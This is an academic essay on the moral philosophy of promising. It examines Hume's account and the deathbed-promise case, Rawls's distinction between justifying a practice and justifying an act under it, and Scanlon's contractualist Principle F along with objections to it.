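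The warning about getting caught is sound advice for most people, but it gives a sensible knave a reason only to cheat rarely and carefully, as he already intended. The appeal to peace of mind depends on feelings that he may lack. Hume therefore has no argument that would move the knave, and he more or less admits it. He does explain why people with an ordinary upbringing would not want to be like the knave.

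David Gauthier thought the knave did much more damage than this. As Cohon reports his argument, Hume believed in the *Treatise* that keeping a promise always benefits the promisor in the long run, and the knave shows that this is false. Hume would then have to fall back on the imaginary act of willing an obligation, but people would stop believing in that act as soon as they thought about it, which would leave human society without any moral foundation.

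Cohon replies that people who have acquired the moral feeling have a real motive, independent of the fiction, for keeping unprofitable promises. She also doubts that Hume held the belief Gauthier attributes to him. Hume did write that every individual gains from justice "on ballancing the account", but he was comparing life under the rules with life in a society that had dissolved. A person can be far better off living among people who keep promises and still lose by keeping a particular promise. Hume notes in the same paragraph that an honest act may impoverish the man who does it.

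Unlike the knave, the son wants the money for other people, so Hume's scorn for "toys and gewgaws" does not apply to him. He might redirect the estate with a clear conscience. A good upbringing would still make him reluctant to betray his father, but he may ask whether he should trust that reluctance when he can see that the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Where the duty gets its authority

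Many modern philosophers who base the duty to keep promises on a social practice also appeal to a moral principle. They argue, for example, that promising is a useful practice, that people ought to follow useful practices they benefit from, and that a promisor ought therefore to keep her word. Readers often assume that Hume argued the same way.

Rachel Cohon has argued that Hume was giving a causal explanation of why people approve of keeping promises and disapprove of breaking them. On her reading, the usefulness of promising explains why people invented it and why sympathy leads them to approve of it, but Hume did not derive the duty to keep promises from that usefulness. He took moral feelings to have authority in themselves and did not think they needed a deeper principle behind them.

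One passage seems to count against her because it sounds like a justification. At the start of *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry*, Hume proposed that public utility is the "sole origin of justice" and that reflections on its benefits are "the sole foundation of its merit". But for Hume, a quality has merit when people who consider it approve of it, so the foundation of its merit may simply be whatever causes their approval. Radcliffe (2025), in *Introduction*, points out that Hume's later works leave out the *Treatise*'s detailed discussion of promises, so the *Treatise* is also the better guide to his view of them.

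People with ordinary moral feelings disapprove of broken promises, and on Cohon's reading that disapproval makes the son's breach wrong. He can therefore be right about the money and still do wrong by breaking his word. If his duty instead followed from the usefulness of promising, he could ask whether that argument holds in his own case, where a secret breach would do more good and leave the practice unharmed. If it did not hold, he would seem to have no duty. Hume also had nothing like Hare's archangel, whose calculations would show that the son had made a mistake by keeping his word.

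The reading also affects a common objection to practice theories, which is that they direct the duty to the wrong party. Critics argue that a duty to support a useful practice would be owed to everyone who benefits from it, not to the promisee in particular. Cohon (2016), in *Promises and Willing to Be Obligated, with (and without) David Hume*, answers that these critics misunderstand the structure of Hume's argument. She concedes that he has difficulty explaining why any duty is owed to a particular person, but thinks that someone who builds on his theory could explain it.

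One way to begin is with Hume's remark that a man who takes another's coat commits a public wrong by violating the rules of property and also does a private harm, because the owner was counting on having the coat. The owner could not have counted on it without the rules, but once they exist he has a complaint of his own. A neighbour left waiting for a promised lift could complain in the same way. On this view, the son would have committed only the public wrong, because his dead father could not make such a complaint.

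If Cohon is right, Hume can tell the son why he feels bound but has no independent proof that he ought to feel that way. If the son came to regard his reluctance as a leftover from childhood, he would find no principle in Hume to correct him. This is close to the difficulty that Christine Korsgaard raised, against which Dannenberg (2021) defends Hume in *Everywhere Chimerical*. The son could only weigh his reluctance against other feelings, such as his concern for the people who need the money. Hume's account does explain why people admire someone who keeps promises despite such concern, since the farmers could have saved their harvests only by relying on such people.

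## Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an act

Rawls thought his account of promising coincided with Hume's in the *Treatise*, but he concentrated on which arguments a promisor may use when deciding whether to keep a promise. He held that the promisor may not argue that breaking it would do more good, even if it would.

Rawls reached this conclusion while defending utilitarianism. Critics said that the theory would require officials to punish innocent people and promisors to break their word whenever doing so produced more good overall. Rawls argued that the critics had confused justifying a practice with justifying a particular action under it, and that the theory looks much stronger once one separates the two, though he did not claim that it was correct.

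### Why J is in jail

Rawls began with legal punishment. On the retributive view, wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, whether or not any good comes of it. On the utilitarian view, past wrongs do not matter in themselves, and only future benefits to society can justify punishment. Many people find both views plausible.

If a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, the father will say that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father will talk about protecting good people from bad ones and being able to sleep at night. He justifies jailing J by a past crime and the practice of jailing people by its future benefits, and the two answers are consistent. A judge has to answer the question about J, and a legislator has to answer the question about jails.

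Retributive arguments therefore suit the judge, and utilitarian arguments suit the legislator. A utilitarian legislator who sets up a criminal law wants judges to convict people for breaking it, not to ask at each trial whether a conviction would do any good. Rawls thought utilitarian arguments could not justify an institution that let officials inflict penalties whenever they believed society would benefit.

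A retributivist may object that people do not deserve to suffer just for breaking a law that is merely useful. Rawls answered that laws which pass the utilitarian test forbid acts that would spread terror and alarm if tolerated, and that retributivists will hardly deny that such acts are wrong. This answer is more convincing for bank robbery than for parking offences.

### Telishment

E. F. Carritt had raised the main objection in 1947. If a very cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals, it might be highly expedient to hang an innocent man whom everyone believed guilty. Carritt thought a utilitarian would have to approve.

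Rawls defined punishment as requiring a breach of an existing law, established at a trial, so a utilitarian might reply that hanging an innocent man does not count as punishment. According to *Hart, Rawls, Searle*, an essay on rules and social institutions, Rawls thought that the state could no more decide to punish an innocent person than a chess player could decide to move a bishop other than diagonally. But he did not rest his case on this definition. He wrote that the real question was whether utilitarian arguments commit people to making the innocent suffer for the good of society, whatever it is called.

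Rawls replied to Carritt mainly by asking who would have the authority to arrange the hanging. He invented the word "telishment" for an institution that would grant this authority. Under telishment, senior judges may arrange the trial and condemnation of an innocent man when they believe this would be best for society. They must consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature, and they may act only during a wave of offences similar to the one they charge him with.

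Rawls asked how anyone could give these officials such a power without letting them telish whomever they liked. People who heard of a conviction would not know whether the man was a criminal or a victim of the authorities, or whether to feel sorry for him, and they would wonder when their own turn might come. He added that punishment works rather like a price system, because people can avoid an action when they know the penalty for it. An institution for condemning the innocent would make about as much sense as a shop where prices change at random and customers learn them only after agreeing to buy.

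Carritt could object that he had imagined one hanging, not an institution, and that the hanging would do good only if the public never found out. But officials need powers to carry out such a hanging, and Rawls required the utilitarian to justify an institution whose offices and powers the public can discover.

His argument depends heavily on this requirement, and some utilitarians would reject it. Sidgwick thought that an act might be right in secret and wrong in public, so he could have condemned a law of telishment and still allowed that a single secret hanging might be right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rawls, "Two Concepts of Rules"*, a handout for an ethics course, asks whether utilitarian considerations would definitely lead people to reject telishment. Rawls claimed only that a utilitarian justification for it was "most unlikely".

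### What a promisor gives up

Rawls thought that Pickard-Cambridge and Ross had both treated the promisor like Carritt's official, as someone entitled to decide by adding up all the consequences. He did not try to defend Pickard-Cambridge's argument about damage to the practice of promising against Ross's objections.

In Rawls's view, the point of promising is "to abdicate one's title to act in accordance with utilitarian and prudential ...". People give up this freedom so that they can settle part of the future and coordinate their plans in advance. The man who promised his neighbour a lift on Friday may no longer drive someone else because he would enjoy the company more or because the other journey would do more good. If he had kept either freedom, she could not count on the lift, just as Hume's farmer could not count on his neighbour's help.

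Utilitarians therefore have a good reason to want a practice that denies promisors any general appeal to utility. Rawls saw no contradiction in this. People can give utilitarian or aesthetic reasons for keeping or changing the rules of chess, but a player cannot properly justify a move with those reasons.

To show that ordinary promising works in this way, Rawls imagined a man who breaks a promise and explains only that breaking it was best on the whole. The man is sincere and his belief is reasonable, so nobody can answer him by finding a mistake in his calculation. Rawls thought people would question whether the man knew what "I promise" means. Adults correct a child who offers this excuse, and children learn what a promise is partly through such corrections.

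This test is not conclusive, since people might be puzzled simply because the man says so little. If he added that he had spent the money on an operation for a sick stranger, many would sympathise. Rawls could reply that the man is now describing an emergency, which the practice may already allow as an excuse. But people would sympathise much less if he had spent the money only on giving the stranger a slightly better holiday.

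The test does separate Rawls from Moore and Hare, whose advice to keep promises no longer applies when a promisor can be sure of his facts. On Rawls's account, a promisor has no defence for a breach even if he correctly judges that it would be best.

### Summaries and practices

Rawls called the distinction between a practice and the actions under it "rather obvious", so he wanted to explain why philosophers had overlooked its importance. He thought they had pictured all rules in a way that fits only some of them.

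He called this picture the summary view. Suppose a fatally ill man asks a visitor what is wrong with him. The visitor considers the consequences and decides not to tell him the truth. After several such cases, she adopts a rule against telling fatally ill people what their illness is. Her rule summarises decisions she made by considering the consequences in each case. It saves time, and she would have no use for it if similar cases never came up again.

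According to Rawls's practice conception, some rules exist to coordinate what people do. In many areas of life, confusion results when each person decides case by case what would be best, and people who try to coordinate by predicting one another's decisions fail. They need a shared activity with rules that everybody knows and treats as settling what to do. Utilitarians can judge whether those rules are good, but the participants do not use them as estimates of what utility requires.

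The visitor's rule concerns things that would exist without it, since people would still fall ill and ask questions. The rules of baseball, by contrast, make certain actions possible. Someone alone in a field can throw a ball, run, swing a piece of wood, or slide into a bag, but can't steal a base, because stealing a base is a move in the game.

Rawls held that saying "I promise" counts as promising only where the practice of promising exists. He therefore argued that it is absurd to suppose people adopted a rule of keeping promises after noticing that doing so usually turned out well. Without an understanding that people keep their promises, they could not have made any promises to learn from. Scanlon's example of strangers on a riverbank who exchange promises without any shared convention challenges this claim.

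People also have different authority over a rule under the two conceptions. On the summary view, anyone may ask whether a rule gives the right answer in a particular case, so the visitor may decide that this patient would rather know. Rawls observed that a society of perfectly rational utilitarians would have no rules of this kind, because its members could work out each case without error.

A batter in baseball is in a different position. He is out after three strikes. If he asks, "Can I have four strikes?", people will assume that he wants to know the rule and will tell him what it is. Suppose he then says that he knows the rule but thinks it would be best on the whole for him to have four strikes on this occasion. Rawls thought the kindest response would be to treat this as a joke. The batter could argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but he would then be arguing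 for changing the rule for every batter.

Rawls made a similar joke about Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. He imagined Bentham playing cricket and explaining that he runs to the other wicket after his partner hits a good ball because it is "the best on the whole". A cricketer actually runs because that is how one scores. Similarly, a promisor explains why he is hurrying to pay someone by saying that he promised to pay today. Rawls thought that anyone who knows this and still asks for a justification must be asking whether people should accept the practice of promising.

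### What an exception is

On the summary view, a rule is general if it gives the correct answer in a large enough share of cases, as in Hare's seat-belt example. An exception is a case where the rule gives the wrong answer, so a person who recognises one has a reason to set the rule aside.

Rawls held that what people call an exception to a rule of a practice is "a qualification or further specification of the rule". In some situations, a baseball batter may run to first base after a third strike if the catcher fails to catch the ball. The full rules already cover a dropped ball, so nobody decides at the time to overlook the rule about three strikes. In the same way, the full rule about promises requires the man to drive his neighbour to the station unless she releases him, so her release does not give him a reason to break it.

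This distinction limits the exceptions a promisor can claim. He has to show that the rules of promising, as people understand them, already include the exception, and everyone in the same position can then claim it too. He cannot argue that the rule does not suit his own case because something about it is special.

Rawls found the summary view in several leading utilitarians. The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin wrote that people should base their rules on utility and their conduct on the rules, which sounds like the practice conception. But Austin also called rules "handy abridgments" of earlier reasoning and thought it absurd to treat them as inflexible in rare cases. John Stuart Mill compared rules to landmarks and direction-posts. Rawls suspected Moore also held the summary view, because Moore described ethical laws as generalisations and predictions.

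Hare refused to call his everyday principles rules of thumb, but they too work as rules do on the summary view, because they are meant to match the archangel's judgement of each case. The handout from MIT OpenCourseWare raises the issue of whether a rule of thumb can be useful if people may question it every time. Hare's solution was to train people to feel reluctant to question their principles. Rawls thought that someone who has made a promise no longer has the authority to question it in that way.

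### Searle's name for these rules

Philosophers now usually call Rawls's practice rules "constitutive rules". Rawls did not use the word "constitutive" in his 1955 essay, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to that essay. The American philosopher John Searle made the term well known in the 1960s. According to *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (Lorini and Żełaniec, 2018), Searle credited the underlying distinction to Rawls. Searle's examples were etiquette, which regulates relationships that exist anyway, and football, which people cannot play without its rules. The Polish legal philosopher Czesław Znamierowski had described very similar "construction norms" in a 1923 lecture.

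Lorini and Żełaniec also retell a story by Hubert Schwyzer about a community in which a priest enacts chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. They believe the crops will flourish if white mates black. The priest follows every rule of chess, but nobody wins or loses, and nobody in the community considers it a game. People therefore need to know the point of an activity, as well as its rules, to understand what the participants are doing. Rawls relied on both in his argument about promising. He claimed that the rules exclude the general utilitarian defence and that the practice would lose its point if they allowed it.

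### Changing office

Rawls used "office" for any role that a practice defines, such as judge, batter or promisor. People who hold an office must defend what they do in it by referring to the rules. They can also criticise the rules, but then they take up another office, that of a reformer or of someone with the power to change the practice.

A judge who thinks a sentencing law is foolish may say so to the legislature, but she must still apply it when she sentences a prisoner. Any discretion she has over the length of the sentence comes from the law. Similarly, a batter who persuaded the authorities to allow four strikes would not receive an extra one in the game he had already lost. The new rule would apply to all batters from the next season.

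On the summary view, a person holds the same office whether he follows a rule or discards it, because either way he is trying to find the best action in each case. Rawls remarked that this amounts to having no offices at all. A promisor who sees himself this way will naturally assume that any argument for changing the rules of promising also gives him a reason to break his promise.

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, similarly distinguished questions asked within the institution of promising from questions about the institution. People can sensibly debate whether to have promises at all, but he wrote that asking within the institution whether one ought to keep one's promises is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. Searle did not believe promises were absolute, although the comparison makes them sound that way. He meant that a promisor ought to keep a promise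 if other things are equal, and he accepted that further considerations can override the obligation.

### The son as a reformer

Rawls applied this to the estate case in a footnote. At first sight, he wrote, the son holds the office of promisor, so he is not allowed to weigh his particular case on general utilitarian grounds. But the son may want to consider himself a reformer instead. Rawls set aside whether someone who has already promised has any right to switch offices, and considered what would follow if the son did switch.

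As a reformer, the son may use utilitarian arguments, but he must apply them to the practice. He has to ask whether the rules of promising should let people set aside private deathbed promises whenever a breach would be best on the whole, not just whether this money would do more good elsewhere. Rawls thought the son would find utilitarian arguments against such a rule, because under it people could no longer ask for and give a kind of promise they often want. The son will therefore not want to change the practice, and as a promisor he has to keep his word.

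Only the father and son know about this promise, but everyone, including other dying people, knows the rules of promising. A reformer has to consider what those people could ask for under the new rules. The son's breach would not harm the practice, but a rule permitting all such breaches would make deathbed promises useless. Rawls can therefore explain why secrecy makes no difference to the son's duty.

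The footnote rules out a general utilitarian defence, but it does not show that the present rules are perfect. The son might propose a narrower exception under which a deathbed promise would lapse if the money could save somebody's life. He would have to state it as a rule that every parent could know about, and then ask whether parents would still find such promises worth having. Many probably would, and some might be relieved to know that their wishes could not stop the money from saving a life. Even if the exception would be a good one, the son could rely on it only if he showed that people already understand promises that way. It would not help him in the estate case, where he has found only a better use for the money.

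Rawls also left a harder case unresolved. The son in his footnote examines the rules and approves of them, but the footnote does not settle whether a promisor who examined them and correctly concluded that they were bad would still have to keep a promise he had made under them.

### The limits of the argument

Rawls's main claim, which he called "rather a logical point", was that when a practice defines a form of action, one can justify a particular action of that form only by referring to the practice. This is the most disputed part of the essay, because a person can apparently accept a practice and still ask whether to do what it requires. *Thompson on Rawls and Practices* (Salvatore, 2015) discusses a related complaint from the philosopher Michael Thompson, who thinks Rawls's idea of a practice is too thin to supply moral reasons, since it covers games as well as promises. Rawls later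 added a moral principle to explain why people should follow the rules of promising.

Rawls thought people could be as radical as they liked about promising, punishment or property, provided they directed their criticism at the practices and at people's acceptance of them. He called it "entirely wrong" to read the essay as saying that people act rightly whenever they follow the practices of their society. Aguayo-Westwood (2025), in *Constitutive rules as a logical problem in the origin of John Rawls' moral philosophy*, argues that this early concern with practices led to Rawls's later work on the justice of a society's basic institutions.

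MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes rule utilitarianism from "utilitarianism about institutions", which holds that people should design their institutions to produce as much welfare as possible. The second description fits Rawls's 1955 essay better, because he did not propose to decide every moral question by finding the most useful rule. He accepted that some rules are summaries or rules of thumb, and expected many borderline cases.

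Rawls also warned that many so-called moral rules may not define practices. He believed his conception was more useful for understanding legal and similar arguments than for understanding most moral ones. A person can help or injure a stranger without rules that make the action possible, so Rawls's argument does not rule out weighing the consequences. The argument also would not apply to the son if his father had only mentioned his hopes for the estate and the son had promised nothing.

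## Scanlon's principle of fidelity

Rawls asked what a promisor may say in his own defence, given that a practice of promising exists. Scanlon asked almost the same question about people who may share no such practice. Suppose a man has deliberately assured his neighbour that he will drive her to the station on Friday. What could he learn before then that would justify not driving her? Scanlon answered with a principle of fidelity, which he called Principle F and derived from a general theory of right and wrong.

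### A test for principles

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it violates "principles for the general regulation of behaviour that no one could reasonably reject". He called this theory contractualism. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) regretted the name because it suggests that morality rests on a real or imaginary agreement. He meant that morality depends on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting a principle.

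To apply the test, one considers everyone who would be affected by a principle permitting some kind of act. Suppose a principle let people give strangers false directions whenever they found it funny. Lost travellers would have a strong objection, since they could no longer safely ask the way. The jokers' only objection to a ban would be that they would miss a joke. Because this objection is so much weaker, the travellers can reasonably reject the permission and the jokers have no reasonable grounds to reject the ban.

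Scanlon compares individuals' reasons rather than adding up their happiness. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, asks why a follower of Sidgwick should accept this, since such a person might think it unreasonable to reject a principle that would produce the greatest total happiness. Darwall found Scanlon's early answer unsatisfactory and suggested that the theory really depends on people's equal standing to demand justifications from one another. Someone who would bear a heavy loss can then ask why he should accept it, and the size of everyone else's gain need not be a sufficient answer.

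A determined utilitarian can reject this starting point. Scanlon admitted that he could not find a deeper one, and called claims about reasons "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)" of his view.

### Duties that a warning can satisfy

People can wrong others by creating false expectations, even without making a promise, and Scanlon set out three duties that cover such cases. The first forbids getting someone to act to his own loss by offering a return one does not intend to give. The second requires due care not to give people false expectations that are likely to cause them significant loss. The third requires anyone who has led another person to expect something, whether deliberately or carelessly, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss she would suffer by relying on it.

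Suppose the man never offered his neighbour a lift, but only mentioned that he drives to the station every Friday and then noticed that she was planning to come along. If he is unsure about this week, due care requires him to tell her. If he changes his mind on Thursday, he can ring her in time for her to book a taxi, and if he leaves it too late, he can pay the fare. These duties protect the neighbour from loss, and a warning or compensation may do that as well as the lift would.

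Keeping a promise takes more than giving warning or compensation. In *Promises and Trust*, Friedrich and Southwood (2011) imagine that Albert has been unfaithful to his wife, Berta, and promises to be faithful from now on. He does not keep this promise by giving her fair notice of his next affair or by compensating her for it afterwards.

### The Guilty Secret

Scanlon used an example he called the Guilty Secret to explain why a promise requires more than preventing the losses caused by relying on it. Harold would be embarrassed if people heard a certain story about him, so he asks an acquaintance who knows it to promise not to tell, and she promises. He would have acted the same way if she had refused, and he makes no plans that depend on her silence. A duty to prevent losses from reliance therefore wouldn't protect him, and neither would a day's warning, but she would still plainly wrong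 him by telling the story.

Scanlon concluded that people value assurance itself, apart from any plans they build on it. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, illustrates this with a mother who asks her son to promise to look after his younger brother during a week abroad. She wants to stop worrying, but mostly she wants the younger boy to be safe. A sedative would only relieve her worry. Scanlon likewise held that people want assurance mainly because they want the thing in question to happen.

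A promisee must be able to have assurance even if the promisor later lets her down. Friedrich and Southwood point out that if assurance required the promised act to happen, nobody could ever break an ordinary promise, because the disappointed promisee would never have had any assurance. They therefore treat assurance as a belief that may prove false.

### The six conditions

Principle F states when giving assurance creates a duty to perform. Applied to the lift, its conditions are these:

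1. The man voluntarily and intentionally leads his neighbour to expect that he will drive her on Friday unless she agrees to his not doing so.
2. He knows that she wants to be sure of this.
3. He acts in order to make her sure, and has good reason to think he has succeeded.
4. She knows that he has these beliefs and intentions.
5. He intends her to know about them, and knows that she does.
6. She knows that he has this knowledge and this intention.

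If all six hold, he must drive her unless she consents to his not doing so or he has some special justification.

The last three conditions ensure that the two people understand each other. Suppose the man wants to calm his neighbour without committing himself, so he leaves his diary open where she will see "station, Friday". She may well come to expect a lift, as he wanted, but she does not know that he meant her to see the page, so he has only given her evidence about his plans.

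A person can meet the conditions without saying "I promise"; "I'll be there, trust me" can be enough. A later version of the principle, which Thomsen quotes, adds that the promisor must act without objectionable constraint and with an adequate understanding of his situation. This excludes the man in Hume's example who promises money to a robber.

The second condition departs from the ordinary idea of a promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, Scanlon accepted that his account is revisionist in some respects; for example, the duty arises only if the promisor knows that the promisee wants assurance. If the man solemnly promises his neighbour a lift without knowing whether she wants to be sure of one, Principle F does not apply.

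### Who could object to the principle?

A promisor might object that Principle F sometimes requires him to do what he no longer wants to do, but he can easily avoid this burden by keeping quiet or by saying, "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." Without the principle, people who want assurance would have no comparable way to get it. Scanlon therefore thought that promisors could not reasonably reject it.

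In this argument, the promisor's choice matters because it protects him from unwanted commitments. Scanlon thought that people have reason to want this protection, and that a principle which provides it is harder to reject. He did not claim that consent has an independent power to create duties.

The protection is not always as easy to use as it looks. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, observes that it can be awkward to disclaim an obligation while trying to reassure a worried parent. A son who says "I won't join the army, Dad, but I reserve the right to change my mind" will probably not reassure his father much. Someone offering a lift, though, can add the disclaimer with almost no difficulty.

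People outside the promise may have a stronger objection. The man's colleague also wants a lift on Friday and would benefit from it slightly more than the neighbour. The colleague never had a chance to avoid the burden, because he was not there when the man made the promise.

### Why a slightly better use does not count

The colleague might propose the principle that an assurance stops binding whenever breaking it would benefit a third party more than keeping it would benefit the promisee. Scanlon replied that such a principle "would render assurances meaningless". Under it, the neighbour, like Rawls's promisee, could not count on the lift. Everyone who wants to give or receive assurance therefore has a strong reason to reject this principle.

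Somebody in desperate need could just as reasonably reject a principle that allowed no exceptions. Scanlon therefore settled on a principle that allows some exceptions for serious need. He did not think anyone could state in the abstract how serious the need must be. But he insisted that, besides comparing what the two people stand to gain, a promisor must consider how far an exception for cases of this kind would damage people's general ability to give and rely on assurances.

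In the chapter on the structure of contractualism, Scanlon described principles as general conclusions about the status of different reasons for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says his theory concerns which reasons and forms of reasoning people can justify, as well as which acts are wrong. So when the colleague asks for a lift, Principle F rules out a slightly greater benefit to someone else as a sufficient reason to leave the neighbour behind, rather than just adding one more reason to take her. A related idea is Joseph Raz's "exclusionary reasons", which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons.

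The man could point out that one missed lift would cost his neighbour only a taxi fare. Scanlon judged principles rather than single acts because people have reason to care about more than the effects of each act. Doing a favour for a stranger once may be a small burden, but a principle that demanded it on every occasion could take over a person's life. People also want to be confident in advance about how others will treat them, which John Stuart Mill called security. The neighbour objects mainly to living under a permission that would leave her unsure of every promise anyone made to her.

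Scanlon argued that his theory avoids a familiar objection to rule consequentialism because it recognizes the value of security, which depends on which principles people accept. The objection is that rule consequentialism "collapses" into act consequentialism, because a rule justified only by the good it does gives no reason to follow it when a breach would do more good. Scanlon's theory would collapse only if nobody could reasonably reject a permission to break a promise whenever that particular breach would bring a larger gain. But people can reasonably reject that permission if security has any weight of its own.

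This argument works only if the morality of an act depends on principles that apply to everyone. Sidgwick, who allowed secret exceptions, would not have accepted this premise. But someone who wants to be able to justify his conduct to others has a reason to accept it, because he could not defend a private exception to the people whose assurances it would undermine.

Ross reached the same verdict on slightly larger benefits by weighing one duty against another. Scanlon doubted that such cases involve two conflicting duties. On his account, the man asks whether people could reasonably reject a principle that includes a certain exception. Scanlon thought this a more informative way to decide, and it is in one respect, since the man has to consider what the exception would do to other people's promises. But he still can't work out from it exactly how much need is enough, so in a hard case he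 may be as uncertain as he would be using Ross's method.

### Promises that nobody believes

Principle F requires the promisor to make the promisee expect something, which is a problem when the promisee expects nothing. Scanlon discussed an example he called the Profligate Pal. The pal has been borrowing money for years, always promising to repay it and never doing so, and nobody believes him any more. He asks a friend for another loan and again promises to repay it. She does not believe him, but she gives him the money out of kindness and does not tell him about her doubts.

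The pal has not led his friend to expect repayment, so Principle F does not require him to repay her, but most people would say he owes her the money. One could reply that she has privately decided to make him a gift, but she has not told him so, and he has no reason to think she has released him. If he believes that his promise convinced her, keeping the money also shows that he is willing to wrong her. That is a serious criticism of his character, though it does not show that he owes her the money.

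Friedrich and Southwood's example of Albert and Berta is harder to answer, because Berta is not making a gift. When Albert promises to be faithful, she tells him she believes he is sincere but is not convinced he won't have another affair, and that she will give him one last chance. Albert has not assured her that he will be faithful. If he is unfaithful again, he can hardly defend himself by pointing out that she never felt sure of him.

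Encarnacion (2014), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, concludes that Scanlon's approach wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. The pal seems to be one of them. Seana Shiffrin agrees with Scanlon that the duty to keep promises does not come from social conventions, but she rejects the requirement that the promisee believe the promisor will perform.

Friedrich and Southwood propose that a promisor invites the promisee to trust him to do something, and that once she accepts, he has a duty not to betray that trust. By trust they mean a certain faith in his character with respect to that action. Berta can accept Albert's invitation even though she is not sure of him.

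But some promisees cannot manage even this much faith. Shaver, in *Promises as Invitations to Trust* (2020), argues that if someone promises to cut your lawn and you accept, he has to cut it even if you cannot trust him. He would not be released even if you arranged for somebody else to do it should he fail. Shaver reports that Southwood and Friedrich have suggested that a person with no trust at all cannot accept a promise. If so, their theory has the same difficulty as Scanlon's with a friend who thinks the pal is hopeless.

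Scanlon's theory could perhaps account for this case by requiring only that the promisor offer assurance and the promisee accept the offer. Berta has a strong reason to want Albert's promise to bind him before she can believe it, since that may be the only way for him to regain her confidence. Albert could have avoided the burden by not promising. The contractualist test might well support such a principle, but the duty would then depend on something closer to the interest in authority over other people's actions that Owens describes in *A Simple Theory of Promising*, rather than on Albert's having given Berta assurance.

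### The dead father

The father in the estate case expected his son to keep the promise. He wanted assurance, the son deliberately gave it, and the father died content. All six conditions of Principle F were met at the deathbed, so it requires the son to do what he promised unless his father consents otherwise, which his father can no longer do.

The remaining worry is that a breach cannot disappoint a dead man. If the father had wanted only peace of mind, he received all of it before he died, and the son could now do as he liked with the money. But the Guilty Secret and Thomsen's example of the two brothers suggest that people want assurance mainly because they want something to happen, and the father wanted the estate to go where he had asked. Philosophers who deny that anything can matter to a person after death will think that this reason ended when he died. Even so, living people have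 reasons to reject a principle that would let survivors ignore such promises, because they may one day want to rely on one.

In a footnote, Scanlon discussed whether someone may break a deathbed promise for the sake of some important good. He thought this depends on whether people's reasons for wanting such promises to bind are strong enough to reject a principle permitting the breach, given what would be lost by rejecting it. He conceded that the answer may not be clear. It is clearer for the son, who has found only a somewhat better use for the money. A principle that let him redirect it would leave dying people with almost no assurance, since survivors can nearly always find a better use for money than the one they promised.

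Rawls reached the same conclusion by asking whether a more permissive practice would be useful. Scanlon asks whether anyone would have good reason to object to the permission, and his answer does not depend on the father and son sharing a practice of promising.

Friedrich and Southwood describe a deathbed promise that is harder for their other rivals to explain. Emily has refused for forty years to make peace with her daughter, Gabriela. She tells her dying husband, Frank, that she will sort things out and asks him to trust her. He thanks her, visibly relieved, and dies. If relying on her means making plans, Frank cannot have been relying on her, and he will not be there to exercise authority over her. But he did receive assurance, so Scanlon's principle can explain why Emily should call Gabriela.

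If Frank had died unconvinced, Principle F would not apply, and the same is true of the father. It is hard to believe that the son's duty depends on whether his father's last thought was confident or sceptical, so the deathbed case raises the same problem as Albert's promise to Berta.

### Assurance without a promise

Friedrich and Southwood also argue that someone can give assurance without taking on a duty to perform. Gazza is a popular customer at a pub. The barman, Wilko, has heard that Gazza interviewed for a job in Wagga Wagga and asks him about it. Gazza sincerely replies that he doesn't want to live there and will turn the job down if he gets an offer. He later gets the offer and changes his mind. Perhaps he should let Wilko know, but it would be absurd to say that he has to stay because of what he told him.

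Principle F can avoid this result on a close reading of its first condition. The promisor must lead the promisee to expect performance *unless she consents to his not performing*. Lewinsohn points out that Southwood and Friedrich neglected these words in an earlier version of their argument. Gazza told Wilko what he wanted to do, but he did not suggest that he would stay even if his wishes changed, or that he would ask for Wilko's permission to leave. By contrast, the neighbour who accepts the promise of a lift expects both the lift and a say in whether the man may cancel it.

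Lewinsohn thinks a more elaborate example defeats this reply as well. Jonah is an observant eighteen-year-old Jew whose father fears he will go to a secular college. Jonah says he would much rather attend a religious one. He adds that a revered local rabbi has announced that Jewish law forbids anyone to enrol in a secular college without their parents' consent. His father can now expect that, even if Jonah's preferences change, he will not attend a secular college without his father's consent. The rabbi turns out to have misread the law, Jonah discovers a secular college he likes, and he enrols. He has disappointed his father, but Lewinsohn thinks he has not broken faith with him as he would have by breaking a promise.

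According to Lewinsohn, the only way to exclude Jonah is to require the promisor to say, in effect, that he will perform unless the other person releases him from this very promise. Principle F would then require only that people keep their promises, which they already knew they must do.

A defender of Scanlon could answer that Jonah's father was counting on a religious law, while the neighbour counts on the man's regard for her, and specifically on his taking seriously her wish to be sure of the lift. Principle F might cover only the second kind of assurance. Thomsen revises Scanlon's theory in a similar direction, adding the promisor's moral regard for the promisee's expectation to answer the charge that the theory is circular.

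Lewinsohn mentions another reply, which is to drop the wording of Principle F but keep the contractualist test. People want to be able to reassure one another sincerely without taking on an obligation or spoiling the effect with a disclaimer, so they might reasonably reject any principle that made every successful reassurance create a duty. A narrower principle would have to leave Gazza and Jonah free to change their minds while still binding the man who promised a lift. Scanlon's argument against reopening promises would apply to the narrower principle too.

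## Whether the duty comes from a social practice or from the assurance given

Scanlon deliberately wrote Principle F without mentioning a practice of promising. Practice theorists answer that nobody could give the assurance he describes unless people already had a custom of keeping their word.

Someone can hold that promises could not exist without a convention, as home runs could not exist without baseball, but deny that the convention gives the duty to keep them its moral force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Hume and the opposite view to Hobbes. Rawls argued in 1955 that promises could not exist without a practice, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he also based the duty on the practice. Scanlon mainly disputes the 1971 claim.

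### Who is wronged

Rawls's 1971 argument relied on a principle of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this principle requires a person to do her part under the rules of an institution if the institution is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits. A man who promises his neighbour a lift gets her to count on him, which he could not do if other people never kept their promises. If he then stays at home, he has benefited from their promise-keeping without doing his part.

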